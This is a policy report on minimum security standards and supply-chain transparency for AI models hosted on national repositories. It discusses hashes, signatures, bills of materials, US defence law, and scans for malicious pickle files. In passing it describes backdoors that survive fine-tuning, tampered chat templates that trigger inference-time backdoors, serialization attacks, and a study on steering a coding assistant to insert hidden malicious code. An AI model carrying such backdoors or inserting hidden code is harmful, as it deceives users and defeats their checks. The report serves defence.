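# Minimum security standards and supply-chain transparency for AI models distributed on national infrastructure

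## How AI models reach users through public infrastructure

An AI model is stored as a set of files. For years, most companies and universities got these files from private hubs such as Hugging Face, a US company whose site lets almost anyone upload or download a model. Governments have now begun distributing models too. India runs a national model repository, and the US Department of Energy is building a research cloud that includes models. A minimum security standard for such services sets the conditions a model must meet before a public body distributes it. Supply-chain transparency requires the organisation offering the model to disclose what it came from and what happened to it before it reached users.

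In this report, national infrastructure means the state-run or state-funded repositories, computing platforms and hosting services through which others obtain or use models. The operator is the body that runs such a service and decides which models to admit. The supplier is the organisation that submits a model, whether or not it trained the model. An admission check is a test that a model must pass before the operator distributes it.

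### What a model download contains

Nearly all of the volume is model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A model is open-weight if anyone may download and run its weights.

The running example is an invented submission in which a university offers a national repository a language model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The university started with an open-weight model from a foreign developer and fine-tuned it, meaning that it trained the model further on its own data. Each parameter takes up two bytes, so the weights come to 8 billion × 2 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB, which the university has split across four files.

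The weights come with several much smaller items. A configuration file records the model's shape (how many layers, how wide) so that software can put 8 billion weights in the right places. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The model receives only those numbers, so changing the tokenizer can change the model's input even if the weights stay the same. Loading code opens the files and assembles the model in memory. A standard software library does this for common designs, but some suppliers ship their own scripts, which then run on the user's machine. The documentation includes a licence and usually a "model card" describing the model's purpose, training data and test results. No technical mechanism ensures that the model card matches the files distributed with it.

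A standard that looked only at weights would therefore cover almost every byte and still miss the parts that are easiest to tamper with.

### From training data to download

The model supply chain is everything a model is built from and passes through: data, base models, code, training systems, repositories and hosts. Sabane and Bissyande's *AI4DVault*, which proposes a secure model registry that nobody has built yet, maps the places along this chain where an attacker can get in. For a model like the university's, the steps and their weak points are roughly as follows.

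1. **Data.** An attacker can plant harmful examples in the training data, or in a crowdsourcing site that feeds it.
2. **Base model.** A supplier who starts from somebody else's model inherits whatever that model contains, and can name the wrong base in the documentation by mistake or on purpose.
3. **Training and fine-tuning.** A compromised software library or training machine can alter the weights while the work is going on, including the copies that long training runs save along the way.
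4. **Preparation for release.** Anyone with write access can edit the finished weights before they leave the building.
5. **Upload.** An impostor can publish a model under a name that appears to belong to a respected organisation.
6. **Storage.** An intruder at the repository can swap a genuine model for a doctored one.
7. **Download and use.** A user can fetch a lookalike with a nearly identical name, or receive a substitute during a routine update.

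The upload risk is harder to spot than it sounds. Sabane and Bissyande describe an experiment in which security researchers at Dropbox registered a model-hub account that seemed to belong to a well-known company. Employees of that company then wrote to ask whether they could join the account and upload their models.

Fine-tuning makes the university's model a derivative model, a category that also includes models made by merging, distilling or compressing others. Derivatives complicate the issues covered in the rest of this report because the supplier can answer for only the last stage of the supply chain. The university knows what it did with the base model, but it knows only what the foreign developer has published about the earlier work.

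### The services and what they ask of a model

Public services deliver models in several ways. A repository gives users the model files. A gateway keeps the files and lets users send questions to the model, so they cannot inspect the weights and depend entirely on the operator's care. A computing programme gives researchers machine time and a choice of models to run.

India's AIKosh is the clearest case of a national repository. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology runs the platform and launched it in March 2025 with about 300 datasets and 80 models. Sachdeva reports in *Accessing AI Data* that it held 13,970 datasets and 329 models on 2 August 2026, with 26,951 registered users and 55,706 downloads. The government's Press Information Bureau (2026) had counted 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February. The number of datasets therefore nearly doubled in about half a year,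 while the number of models grew by a fifth, or roughly ten a month. At that rate, a person could examine every new model with some care, which would be impractical on a hub the size of Hugging Face.

IndiaAI, the government programme that includes AIKosh, accepts models for the platform from organisations but not from individuals. Each model must include complete metadata, licensing information and a description. Reviewers check platform compliance, "ethical alignment" and technical completeness, and every item goes through automated and manual validation before publication. According to AIKosh, an administrator at the contributing organisation and another at the platform must both verify an upload, and the organisation must prove its identity with a document such as a tax registration.

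AIKosh therefore has a fairly good idea of who is uploading, but its published rules specify no security test for the model itself. The protections AIKosh lists (single sign-on, access controls, encryption, a firewall) defend the portal and its files against outsiders, but don't stop someone from uploading a harmful file through the normal process. The automated validation may well include a malware scan, but suppliers can't tell from the rules what checks their models must pass. Sachdeva worries that verification, at least for data, has not kept up with fast growth, and proposes a team of specialists to check quality. Limited funding may partly explain the gap. In the budget Sachdeva reproduces, the programme's "Safe & Trusted AI" pillar gets ₹20.46 crore out of ₹10,371.92 crore, about 0.2%.

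Europe's AI-on-Demand platform, a catalogue that grew out of EU-funded research projects, leaves security and legal compliance almost entirely to uploaders. Its *Terms of Use* forbid users to upload "viruses or malicious code" and require them to confirm that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but the platform does not check uploads before admitting them. Anyone may flag content as illegal, and the platform promises to review the report. It offers its services "as is", without warranty, and asks people who find a vulnerability in a shared resource to report it to whoever shared it. The terms also name no legal entity as operator, which would make it hard to determine who must comply with a binding standard.

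The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is an American programme that gives research teams computing time, datasets, software and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, together with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, and is turning the pilot into a permanent service. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports support for more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024. It states no conditions for the models that contributors provide. In one project the report highlights, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR machines to study whether somebody could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output looked normal.

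### The Genesis Mission and its security duties

The most ambitious of these efforts is the Genesis Mission, a US programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with AI. It runs on the American Science and Security Platform. The American Science Cloud, a self-described cornerstone of that platform, links models, data and computers across the department's laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of first-year projects at 297. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported in late November that around 15 federal agencies had joined and that a consortium of outside partners had grown from about 40 organisations in July to around 70.

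Unlike the other services, this one rests on a presidential order with security language in it. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) gives the Secretary of Energy several relevant duties:

- The platform must meet security requirements that include "applicable classification, supply chain security, and Federal cybersecurity standards and best practices" (section 3(b)).
- Within 120 days, which meant by late March 2026, the Secretary had to identify a first set of data and model assets, "including digitization, standardization, metadata, and provenance tracking" (section 3(d)(i)). Provenance is the record of where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it.
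- A plan for bringing in outside datasets must contain "appropriate risk-based cybersecurity measures" (section 3(d)(ii)).
- Collaborators from outside the federal government who use its datasets, models and computers must face "uniform and stringent" access processes and cybersecurity standards (section 5(c)(iii)).
- Users and collaborators must go through "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" (section 5(c)(iv)).

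For federal agencies that contribute data and infrastructure, section 5(a)(iii) goes no further than encouraging them to take risk-based security measures.

The order's strictest wording applies to people and addresses a real concern, that they might steal or misuse federal models and data. Protecting researchers from bad models is a separate concern, and the order comes closest to it in section 3(b), which uses the phrase "supply chain security" without defining it. Provenance tracking covers only the initial assets, and the order sets no format for the records and no consequence if they are missing. The annual report to the President must cover the platform's status, users, research results and partnerships, but it need not cover security. An injured user could not sue under the order, because section 7(c) rules out any enforceable right.

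The public documentation also describes more checks on users than on models. American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* requires users to have an institutional login, project approval and a password of at least 16 characters, but describes no equivalent process for admitting a model. Users reach models through a gateway, and American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* lists model evaluations among the features that are "planned but not yet active". In April 2026 the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* described a secure repository with a card for every model and tools to test models for robustness and safety, but gave no score that would keep a model out. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the video from the department's July demonstration included the promise "No waiting on procurement". Researchers will welcome that,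 but procurement is often when a university's own security staff can ask questions, so skipping it shifts their job to the platform's operator.

The programme has begun to seek models for download as well. In the summer of 2026 it announced a family of open-weight models for science, the first of them built with Arcee, a US company, and invited other organisations to contribute their own. The Department of Energy (2026) attaches one condition relevant to security, that such models "should have transparent provenance". Organisations offering training data or test environments go through five review gates, including one for rights and handling and one for technical integration, but those offering a finished model are given only an email address.

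Responsibility for safeguards then passes to the institutions that use the model. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* states that open weights do not remove the need for evaluations, sandboxing and audit logs, and that the institution doing the work "must still design and enforce those controls". This is a reasonable requirement for a national laboratory, but a harder one for a small company that downloads the same files.

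None of the four services sets a binding security minimum for models in its published admission rules, so a university cannot currently find a list of the security requirements its model must meet. This finding is most certain for AIKosh and AI-on-Demand, which wrote their rules for uploaders. It is less certain for the Genesis Mission, because the Department of Energy also lists a separate "Registry of governance" that may contain its own release rules, and because other laws govern classified work and defence procurement.

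### Hashes, signatures, attestations and bills of materials

Anyone writing such a list would start with four tools, all of which come from ordinary software.

A hash is a short value computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. A user who downloads the university's four weight files can compute their hashes and compare them with the ones the university announced. This comparison is reliable only if the announced hashes come from a trustworthy source, since an intruder who can replace a file on a server can usually replace the hash printed next to it. Sabane and Bissyande's design also uses the hash as the file's address in the registry, so a changed file automatically has a new address and nobody can quietly overwrite the old version.

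A digital signature lets users detect whether an intruder has changed the list of hashes. The supplier signs the list with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that list. One signature can and should cover the tokenizer, the configuration and any loading code along with the weights, because even the small files can do a lot of damage.

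An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made or checked a file. The university might attest that these four files came from a particular fine-tuning run, and name the computing cluster and base model used. A testing laboratory might attest that it ran certain tests on them. The signature doesn't prove that the statement is true, but it does prove who made it, so a false statement can be traced to its signer.

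A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone finds a flaw in a component, an organisation can search its SBOMs to see which of its products contain that component. An SBOM for AI, also called an AIBOM, also lists models, datasets and the systems around them. The university's AIBOM would name the foreign base model, the fine-tuning data and the software used in training.

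### Integrity and trustworthiness

These four mostly establish a model's integrity, meaning that the files are what the supplier made. They don't establish its trustworthiness, which is whether what the supplier made is safe to use.

Suppose the foreign base model contains a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and the backdoor survives the fine-tuning. The university, unaware of it, hashes its four files, signs the list and attests truthfully to everything it did. When a hospital downloads the model, every check passes even though the backdoor is still there. Conversely, a model with no signature may be harmless.

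Ordinary software has the same gap, but people can narrow it by reading the source code or by rebuilding the program and comparing the results. Neither method works well for an AI model. Sabane and Bissyande point out that human auditors cannot read meaning from a model's weights, and that training is not fully scripted or deterministic, so a second run may not reproduce the first. Evidence about safety therefore has to come mainly from testing the model and checking what its supplier says about its origins.

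Even an operator short of money needs to fund integrity checks as well as testing, because test results are worthless without integrity. If the repository tests the university's model on Monday and somebody replaces one of the four files on Tuesday, the report describes a model that no user will receive. A recorded hash ties the report to the files that were tested.

Under AIKosh's published rules, the university would register, prove its identity, and supply the model's metadata, licence and description. Two administrators would verify the upload. No published rule would require the university to show that the 16 GB of files it started from were the ones the foreign developer released.

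## Deciding which models are covered and how strictly

Before writing any tests, the drafter of a minimum standard has to decide which models to cover, whether to bind suppliers, operators or both, and what should make the requirements stricter for some models than for others.

### Every model or only the powerful ones

If the standard covered only models above a certain size or capability, reviewers would have less work and could concentrate on the few that might do the most damage. A student's small translation model, for example, would not need review.

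However, many of the risks in downloading a model don't depend on its capability. Malicious loading code can take over a user's machine whether the model has 8 million parameters or 800 billion, and an impostor can put a respected university's name on a model of any size. A size limit also becomes outdated quickly, because developers keep making smaller models more capable. A national repository may not need a size limit if it grows as slowly as AIKosh.

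It makes more sense to apply the quick checks to every model and use the threshold only for the slow ones. An ordinary computer can hash the university's 16 GB in about a minute. Looking for planted behaviour takes specialists far longer, so someone has to choose which models they examine.

### Supplier, operator or both

The case for binding suppliers is that they know the most about how their models were made. But a rule that binds only suppliers, as AI-on-Demand's terms do, depends on them being honest and careful.

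The operator is easier to hold to account because the state runs or funds it. The operator can also inspect every file before users see it, but it can't tell from the files what data the university used. Neither rule applies to the foreign developer of the base model, who may never have heard of the repository.

A workable standard therefore binds both the supplier, who must provide the evidence, and the operator, who must check it and refuse the model if the evidence falls short.

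### Capability, use or number of users

Recent American defence legislation contains an example of each way to scale the duties. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Gillibrand introduced in June, would scale them by capability. It would let the Secretary of Defense designate "frontier" models based on factors including scale, capability and potential for misuse. Companies supplying those models would have to report stolen weights, poisoned training data or a compromised supply chain within 72 hours, and a newly found backdoor within seven days.

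Capability is a practical criterion because an operator can measure it, at least roughly, before distributing a model. But it is a poor guide to the risk of using an ordinary model for sensitive work. The same 8-billion-parameter model might summarise seminar notes at one institution and sort patients by urgency at another, where an error could kill someone.

The bill handles this with a separate list of "high-consequence" uses, such as support for lethal targeting, which a senior official would have to approve in writing. Congress has already enacted a milder version in section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly US defence policy law. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold review it in *The NDAA* (2026). Section 1533 requires a Pentagon team to set assessment levels for models according to "ultimate use case-based risk", a phrase the law does not define.

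Scaling requirements by use suits an organisation that controls how the model is used. A hospital knows what it wants the model for, and a gateway operator can at least ask its users. A repository that distributes model files relies on the supplier's description of the intended use, but downloaders can use the model for something else.

Section 1533 also sets a user threshold. The team must assess "major" AI systems, meaning those that at least 500 people in the department use each year. The definition excludes systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential roles, may have very few users.

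A threshold of 500 downloads is even less suitable for a repository. Even if every download in Sachdeva's AIKosh count had been of a model rather than a dataset, the average would be 55,706 ÷ 329, or about 169 per model, so the threshold would probably exempt most of the catalogue. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people a model affects, since one company can download a model once and use it to serve a million customers. A download count is more useful for deciding when to review a model again after admission.

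### What sections 1512 and 1513 require

Two other sections of the same act deal directly with the security of AI models. They apply only to the Department of Defense and its contractors, not to AIKosh or the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, but they show how a legislature answered the drafter's questions in law.

The first, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), orders a department-wide policy for the cybersecurity of AI systems and the models in them. The policy must address seven threats:

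- **Model serialization attacks**, in which someone hides harmful code in the format that stores a model.
- **Model tampering**, or unauthorised changes to the model itself.
- **Data leakage**, when a system exposes information it should keep private.
- **Adversarial prompt injection**, in which text that the model reads contains instructions from an attacker.
- **Model extraction**, or reconstructing a private model from its answers.
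- **Jailbreaks**, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Supply chain attacks**, which strike at something the model depends on.

An operator that distributes model files can do a lot about serialization attacks, tampering and supply chain attacks, because it can block a bad file before anyone downloads it. It can do much less about prompt injection and jailbreaks, which happen later, when the model runs on someone else's computer. Model extraction is irrelevant once anyone can download the weights. A drafter who copied the whole list of threats would give a repository several duties it cannot carry out.

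U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for contractors, and then to write those standards into procurement rules. It defines covered technology broadly, as any AI system that the department acquires and "all associated components" of its development and deployment: source code, model weights, training methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy.

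A national standard should also protect the operator's own testing software, which is easy to overlook. Someone who tampers with it can get a bad model approved without changing the model.

The section binds any entity that has a contract or other agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host covered technology. It therefore covers hosting companies as well as developers, and the rules must be "calibrated" to the task each one performs. It does not cover someone who posted a base model online without such an agreement. A repository could copy this approach by requiring every supplier to accept a submission agreement, but that agreement would not bind a third party whose base model the supplier used.

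Security must be proportional to the harm that would follow if someone stole or tampered with the technology, and the framework must give priority to the most capable systems. Its top tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, which include intelligence networks and weapons. The section names no lower tiers and sets no numerical boundaries between tiers, which leaves most of the tiering to the Pentagon. Where feasible, the additional requirements for the top tier should suit all the department's software, with special components for highly capable AI.

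Congress also required the Secretary to weigh "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the benefit of reducing security risks. It gave no method for comparing the two, so the outcome will depend heavily on who does the comparison. Basumallik and colleagues cite a January 2026 strategy memo by Secretary Pete Hegseth, which contains the line "speed wins", as a sign that the department will probably favor speed.

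The act became law on 18 December 2025, which produces the following timetable.

| Requirement | Due |
|---|---|
| Section 1512: department-wide policy | 16 June 2026 |
| Section 1513: status update to Congress | 16 June 2026 |
| Section 1512: report on current practices and gaps | 31 August 2026 |
| Section 1533: assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| Section 1533: assessments of major systems | 1 January 2028 |
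| Section 1513: the framework and contractor rules | No date |

### What the Pentagon has issued since

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 2026 dates. The status update and the report go to congressional committees, and neither section requires the department to publish them. In August, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* still described the report as three weeks away.

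The first of two related public documents is a Pentagon instruction on software development that took effect on 8 September. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and to keep that record with the evidence about the finished product, "analogous to the SBOM". Each part of the department must also assess the risks of an AI capability for its particular use before deploying it. This is a transparency rule, but it covers only how the department builds software with AI and is much narrower than the policy section 1512 requires.

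Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build its AI framework, as far as feasible, on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a tiered set of security controls for defence contractors. In July, however, the Pentagon suspended the next phase of that scheme. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) instructs contracting officers to remove or revise CMMC requirements in new and existing contracts, but it keeps an older baseline of controls in force and still allows contractors to assess themselves.

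Congress told the Pentagon to extend CMMC, a scheme the Pentagon has partly suspended. Even before the suspension, Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) warned that CMMC, which grew out of the defence act for fiscal 2020, had taken until autumn 2025 to finalise. A national repository that waited for the American framework before writing its own rules could be delayed for years.

### A general baseline from Europe

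The European standard EN 304 223 instead has one set of provisions for AI systems in general, with no tiers. ETSI, a European standards body, developed it from the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the UK government published in January 2025. The standard and the code are both voluntary, unlike the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for software and connected devices, but a government could make either one a condition of using its repository.

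The code has 13 principles, and the standard keeps them. These are the provisions that matter most for a model that one organisation makes and another downloads:

- Developers publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they release, so that recipients can check them.
- Developers document the model's design, and should include the sources of its training data, its intended scope and its limitations.
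- Developers put models through security testing before release.
- Developers and deployers follow secure supply-chain processes.
- An organisation that adopts a poorly documented or poorly secured model justifies that choice in writing, assesses the risk and adds protections to compensate.
- Organisations rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use.
- Developers provide security updates where possible, tell users about them, and test a major update as if it were a new model.

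For a repository, this is a better starting point than section 1513 because the provisions concern what passes between a supplier and a user, whatever their contract. They also cover anyone who adapts a model, so they apply to the university as well as the foreign developer. The provision on poorly documented models is especially useful for derivatives because it allows people to build on a base model with an unclear history but makes them responsible for that decision.

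The code has two weaknesses for this purpose. Its hash provision does not by itself require a signature, so users still need a trustworthy source for the hash. The code also assigns its duties to roles such as developers and "system operators" (organisations that deploy AI in their own infrastructure). A gateway that runs models for its users fits that description, but a repository that only stores and hands out files does not clearly fit any of the roles. A national standard based on the code would have to add the operator's duties.

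### Why standards against theft fit closed models

Much of the best-known work on securing AI models is about how a company can stop spies and criminals from stealing weights it wants to keep secret, which is a different problem from the one addressed here. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND, set out five security levels for this purpose. Nevo, who co-wrote the report, explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that level 2 stops opportunistic professionals but not crime syndicates or insiders, while level 5 should protect against the most capable nation states. Full-scale data centres at level 5 would cost tens of billions of dollars, and only vetted people who need to be there would have access.

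None of that secrecy helps once the weights are public, because a foreign intelligence service that wants the university's model can download it from the repository.

Part of the scheme is still worth keeping, though, because Nevo also wants to protect models from malicious modification and sabotage. Those risks are just as serious for a public model, and arguably more so, since one altered file in a national repository reaches everyone who downloads it. The university should control who can change the weights before release, and the operator should do the same for the copies it stores. Theft protection still matters for anything the university has not published, such as confidential records in its fine-tuning data.

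Section 1513 ties security to the consequences of theft or tampering, but theft of an open-weight model's weights has no consequences. An operator that scored theft and tampering together could therefore put a very popular open model in a low tier, even though tampering with it would harm thousands of users. A drafter borrowing from section 1513 should have repositories score tampering alone and factor in how many people depend on the file.

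### Exclusion by country of origin

Some governments prefer to base coverage on where a model comes from. The U.S. Congress took this approach in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, which gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

The section automatically bans AI from two named Chinese companies, DeepSeek and High Flyer, and from entities that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. Many summaries describe the ban more broadly. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* says it covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it similarly. For other companies based in those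 four countries, or on certain US government lists, the Secretary only has to consider issuing guidance, and contractors may use their models unless he issues it. He can also waive the ban for research, testing and several other purposes.

There is a serious argument for origin rules. A government can pressure companies in its territory, and nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights. If tests can't rule out planted behaviour, knowing who had the chance to plant it has some value. An origin rule is also easy to apply to a model distributed under its maker's name.

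An origin rule works much less well further down the supply chain. Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any "successor" to it, but does not mention models that other people derive from DeepSeek's. If the university's foreign developer were DeepSeek, it is unclear whether the section would cover the fine-tuned model. A draft clause for civilian purchasing, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also leaves the status of derived models unclear. It defines "American AI Systems" as those "developed and produced in the United States", which does not settle whether a Chinese model fine-tuned by an American laboratory qualifies. Suppliers can also evade an origin rule by leaving the base model out of the documentation.

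Lists of companies add complications because a company's legal status can change while its models stay the same. This happened with Alibaba, a major Chinese developer of open-weight models. The Pentagon has named it a Chinese military company, which puts it among the companies whose AI the Secretary could exclude but doesn't trigger the ban. In July a federal court temporarily blocked one consequence of the listing, a rule about lobbyists, and the Pentagon told its contracting officers to keep treating Alibaba as listed for all other purposes.

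Technical criteria that apply to every supplier avoid these problems. They catch a harmful file from a friendly country, which an origin rule would allow, and they give foreign suppliers a way to qualify. But they catch only what the tests can find. How much weight to give origin therefore depends on how good the tests for planted behaviour are and how much harm could result if they fail.

For a general repository, the sensible compromise is to make suppliers disclose the origin of every base model and to test a model more thoroughly if its origin is a concern. Excluding such models outright is easier to defend for military and intelligence systems, where one missed backdoor could be disastrous and the buyer can afford an alternative. Even then, someone needs permission to study the excluded models, which is presumably why Congress included the waiver for testing.

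### The burden on small suppliers

Open-weight developers worry that rules like these will do more harm than good. Their case appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July whose signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Hugging Face and Arcee. They argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training one from scratch, let customers avoid depending on a single provider, and let many independent teams look for flaws. They warn that "premature restrictions" would stifle competition or push innovation overseas.

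The letter gives no figures for what compliance would cost a small supplier, but CMMC suggests the worry is reasonable. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that the suspension followed government research suggesting the policy would drive many businesses out of the defence industry, and mentions an estimated cost to small businesses of over $7 billion. A university group with one model and a two-year grant cannot spread the cost of a compliance department over many contracts, as large companies can.

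The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Nobody can recall a model after distribution, which is a good reason to check it beforehand. The benefit of many independent teams also depends on their knowing that they all have the same files, which hashes and signatures establish.

An admission check also restricts suppliers much less than the measures the letter discusses. A supplier that fails the check can still publish the model anywhere else and loses only the state's help in distributing it. For the same reason, the check should not conflict with the Trump administration's position, which the Washington Examiner describes as rejecting any new licensing regime for AI development.

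CMMC is useful here mainly as a warning about design, because it imposes controls on a contractor's organisation that are expensive even if the contractor sells little. A model standard can attach most of its duties to the model files instead. The university would sign the files, list what went into them and answer questions about the base model, while the operator would pay for scanning and testing. A small team may still struggle to document a base model that somebody else made. But the largest costs would fall on the operator, which has a public budget and can test a popular base model once and reuse the results for every derivative.

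### A tier for the university's model

A repository following this reasoning could use just two tiers. The standard tier would apply to every model and require safe files, a valid signature, a bill of materials, evidence for the claimed base model and a basic test for planted behaviour. The higher tier would add deeper testing by people independent of the supplier. It would apply to a model if the supplier offered the model for work where errors could seriously hurt people, if tests showed that the model gave substantial help with activities such as cyberattacks, or if the origin of its base model raised a particular concern.

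Suppose the university describes its model as a general assistant for teaching and research, names the base model, and reports abilities typical of other 8-billion-parameter models. If the base model's foreign developer is not on any list that the repository's government uses, the university's model belongs in the standard tier. A foreign base model does not by itself move it up a tier, but the university must show which model it started from.

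If the university advertised the model for medical use, it would go into the higher tier before admission. If a hospital downloaded the general version and decided to use it with patients, the repository's operator would have no way of knowing, so the hospital would have to be responsible for testing it for that use. The operator could state this on the download page and schedule a second review once the model passed 500 downloads.

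## Checking model files for harmful code

The first requirement of the standard tier is that model files be safe to open. The danger in opening most kinds of file comes from bugs in the program that reads them. Some model formats are riskier because they are designed to run code when loaded.

### How pickle rebuilds a model

Most AI researchers write in Python, which comes with a format called pickle for saving objects to disk. A model in memory is a nested structure of layers, settings and references to library code. Pickle saves this structure as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, and Python carries them out in order when somebody loads the file.

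*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the security-relevant instructions in a model file into three groups: those that import a function from the software on the user's machine, those that run a function on inputs from the file, and those that change existing objects. A harmless file might import a function that builds an array and run it on the stored numbers, but a malicious file can use the same instructions to import a function that issues operating-system commands. In both cases, the code runs with the user's permissions before the model answers any questions.

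PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, stores pickle data in its standard files, so many suppliers use pickle without choosing it. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%). The publishers of these models included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular model had 7.2 million downloads a month.

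### Formats that hold only numbers

A safetensors file contains blocks of numbers, preceded by a header that lists each block's name, shape and position. Loading software reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or running a function, so an attacker can't use one to run code during loading, as they can with a pickle file. The model's structure comes from a separate configuration file.

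PyTorch also offers a "weights-only" setting that opens pickle files but permits only a short list of functions. This is a useful safeguard for old files, but restricting pickle can block legitimate models. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a restricted loader from another research group, blocked 51 of 252 harmless models.

### Code outside the weights

Safetensors protects only the weights, and a model may also come with code. Researchers who invent a new kind of layer often have to supply Python code for it because no standard library implements it yet. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom loading code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. On ModelScope, a Chinese hub, the share was 4.65%.

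They also ran several code-checking tools on these scripts. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but more than three-quarters of its findings concerned a low-risk debugging statement. Semgrep flagged 4.6%, and its most common finding was the unsafe loading of other files. These are weaknesses rather than signs of malice, but they mean that a supplier can store the weights in safetensors and still ship a script that opens a pickle file.

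Chat templates are easier to overlook. A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation in the format the model learned during training, and it runs every time somebody uses the model. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tampered template can make a model misbehave on certain requests without any change to its weights, and that Hugging Face's automated scans did not catch the paper's test files.

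They also found only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files. Most suppliers evidently reuse somebody else's template, so an operator can compare each template with the base developer's original and have a person read only the differences.

Finally, a model depends on software libraries that its supplier did not write. Attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, that installed cryptocurrency miners. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) recounts that developers of other projects discovered the problem when their own applications started mining. An operator that checked only the model files would have missed the malicious code.

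### How many public models are malicious

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) is the newest large measurement. Its tool, ModelShield, loads each model in an isolated process, runs it on made-up input and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting a server. It then compares the calls that the model triggered with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour.

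Researchers scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, a data science site. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 2,560 of the models scanned there. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine and was downloaded 108 times in the three days before they found it. The other collected information about the machine and sent it out.

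The true number of malicious models is probably higher than the 41 ModelShield found. Ali and Case ran four static scanners, which inspect a file without running it, on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed that 8 were malicious. ModelShield had caught 5 of those 8. If it missed the same share across all the models, the total would be about 66, though 8 cases are too few for a firm estimate.

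At the rate measured on Hugging Face, a catalogue the size of AIKosh's, with 329 models, would contain 0.13 malicious models on average, so most likely none. A state repository that verifies its suppliers might have a lower rate, but it might also have a higher one because it would be an attractive target. The case for checking is that one malicious file can do a lot of damage and checking takes little time. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model.

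The static scanners wrongly flagged 557 of the 10,000 models, or about 5.6%, which is 70 false alarms for every malicious model. At that rate, scanning 105,000 models would produce nearly 6,000 false alarms to investigate. AIKosh adds roughly ten models a month and could expect about one false alarm every two months. A national repository can therefore have a person investigate every alarm.

### What scanners get wrong

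Ali and Case compared the four static scanners on the 41 malicious models and on a separate set of 252 harmless files.

| Scanner | Malicious models detected (of 41) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 16 (6%) |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 91 (36%) |

ModelShield is missing from the table because it found the 41 models in the first place, so its perfect score on them means little.

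Many of these errors occur because static scanners rely heavily on lists of forbidden or permitted functions. A list of forbidden functions is never complete, and many functions on it also have legitimate uses. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample "unsafe", but all 21 were harmless. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it could scan (25%). That is four times the rate in the table, so an operator should measure false alarms on its own catalogue before relying on a published figure.

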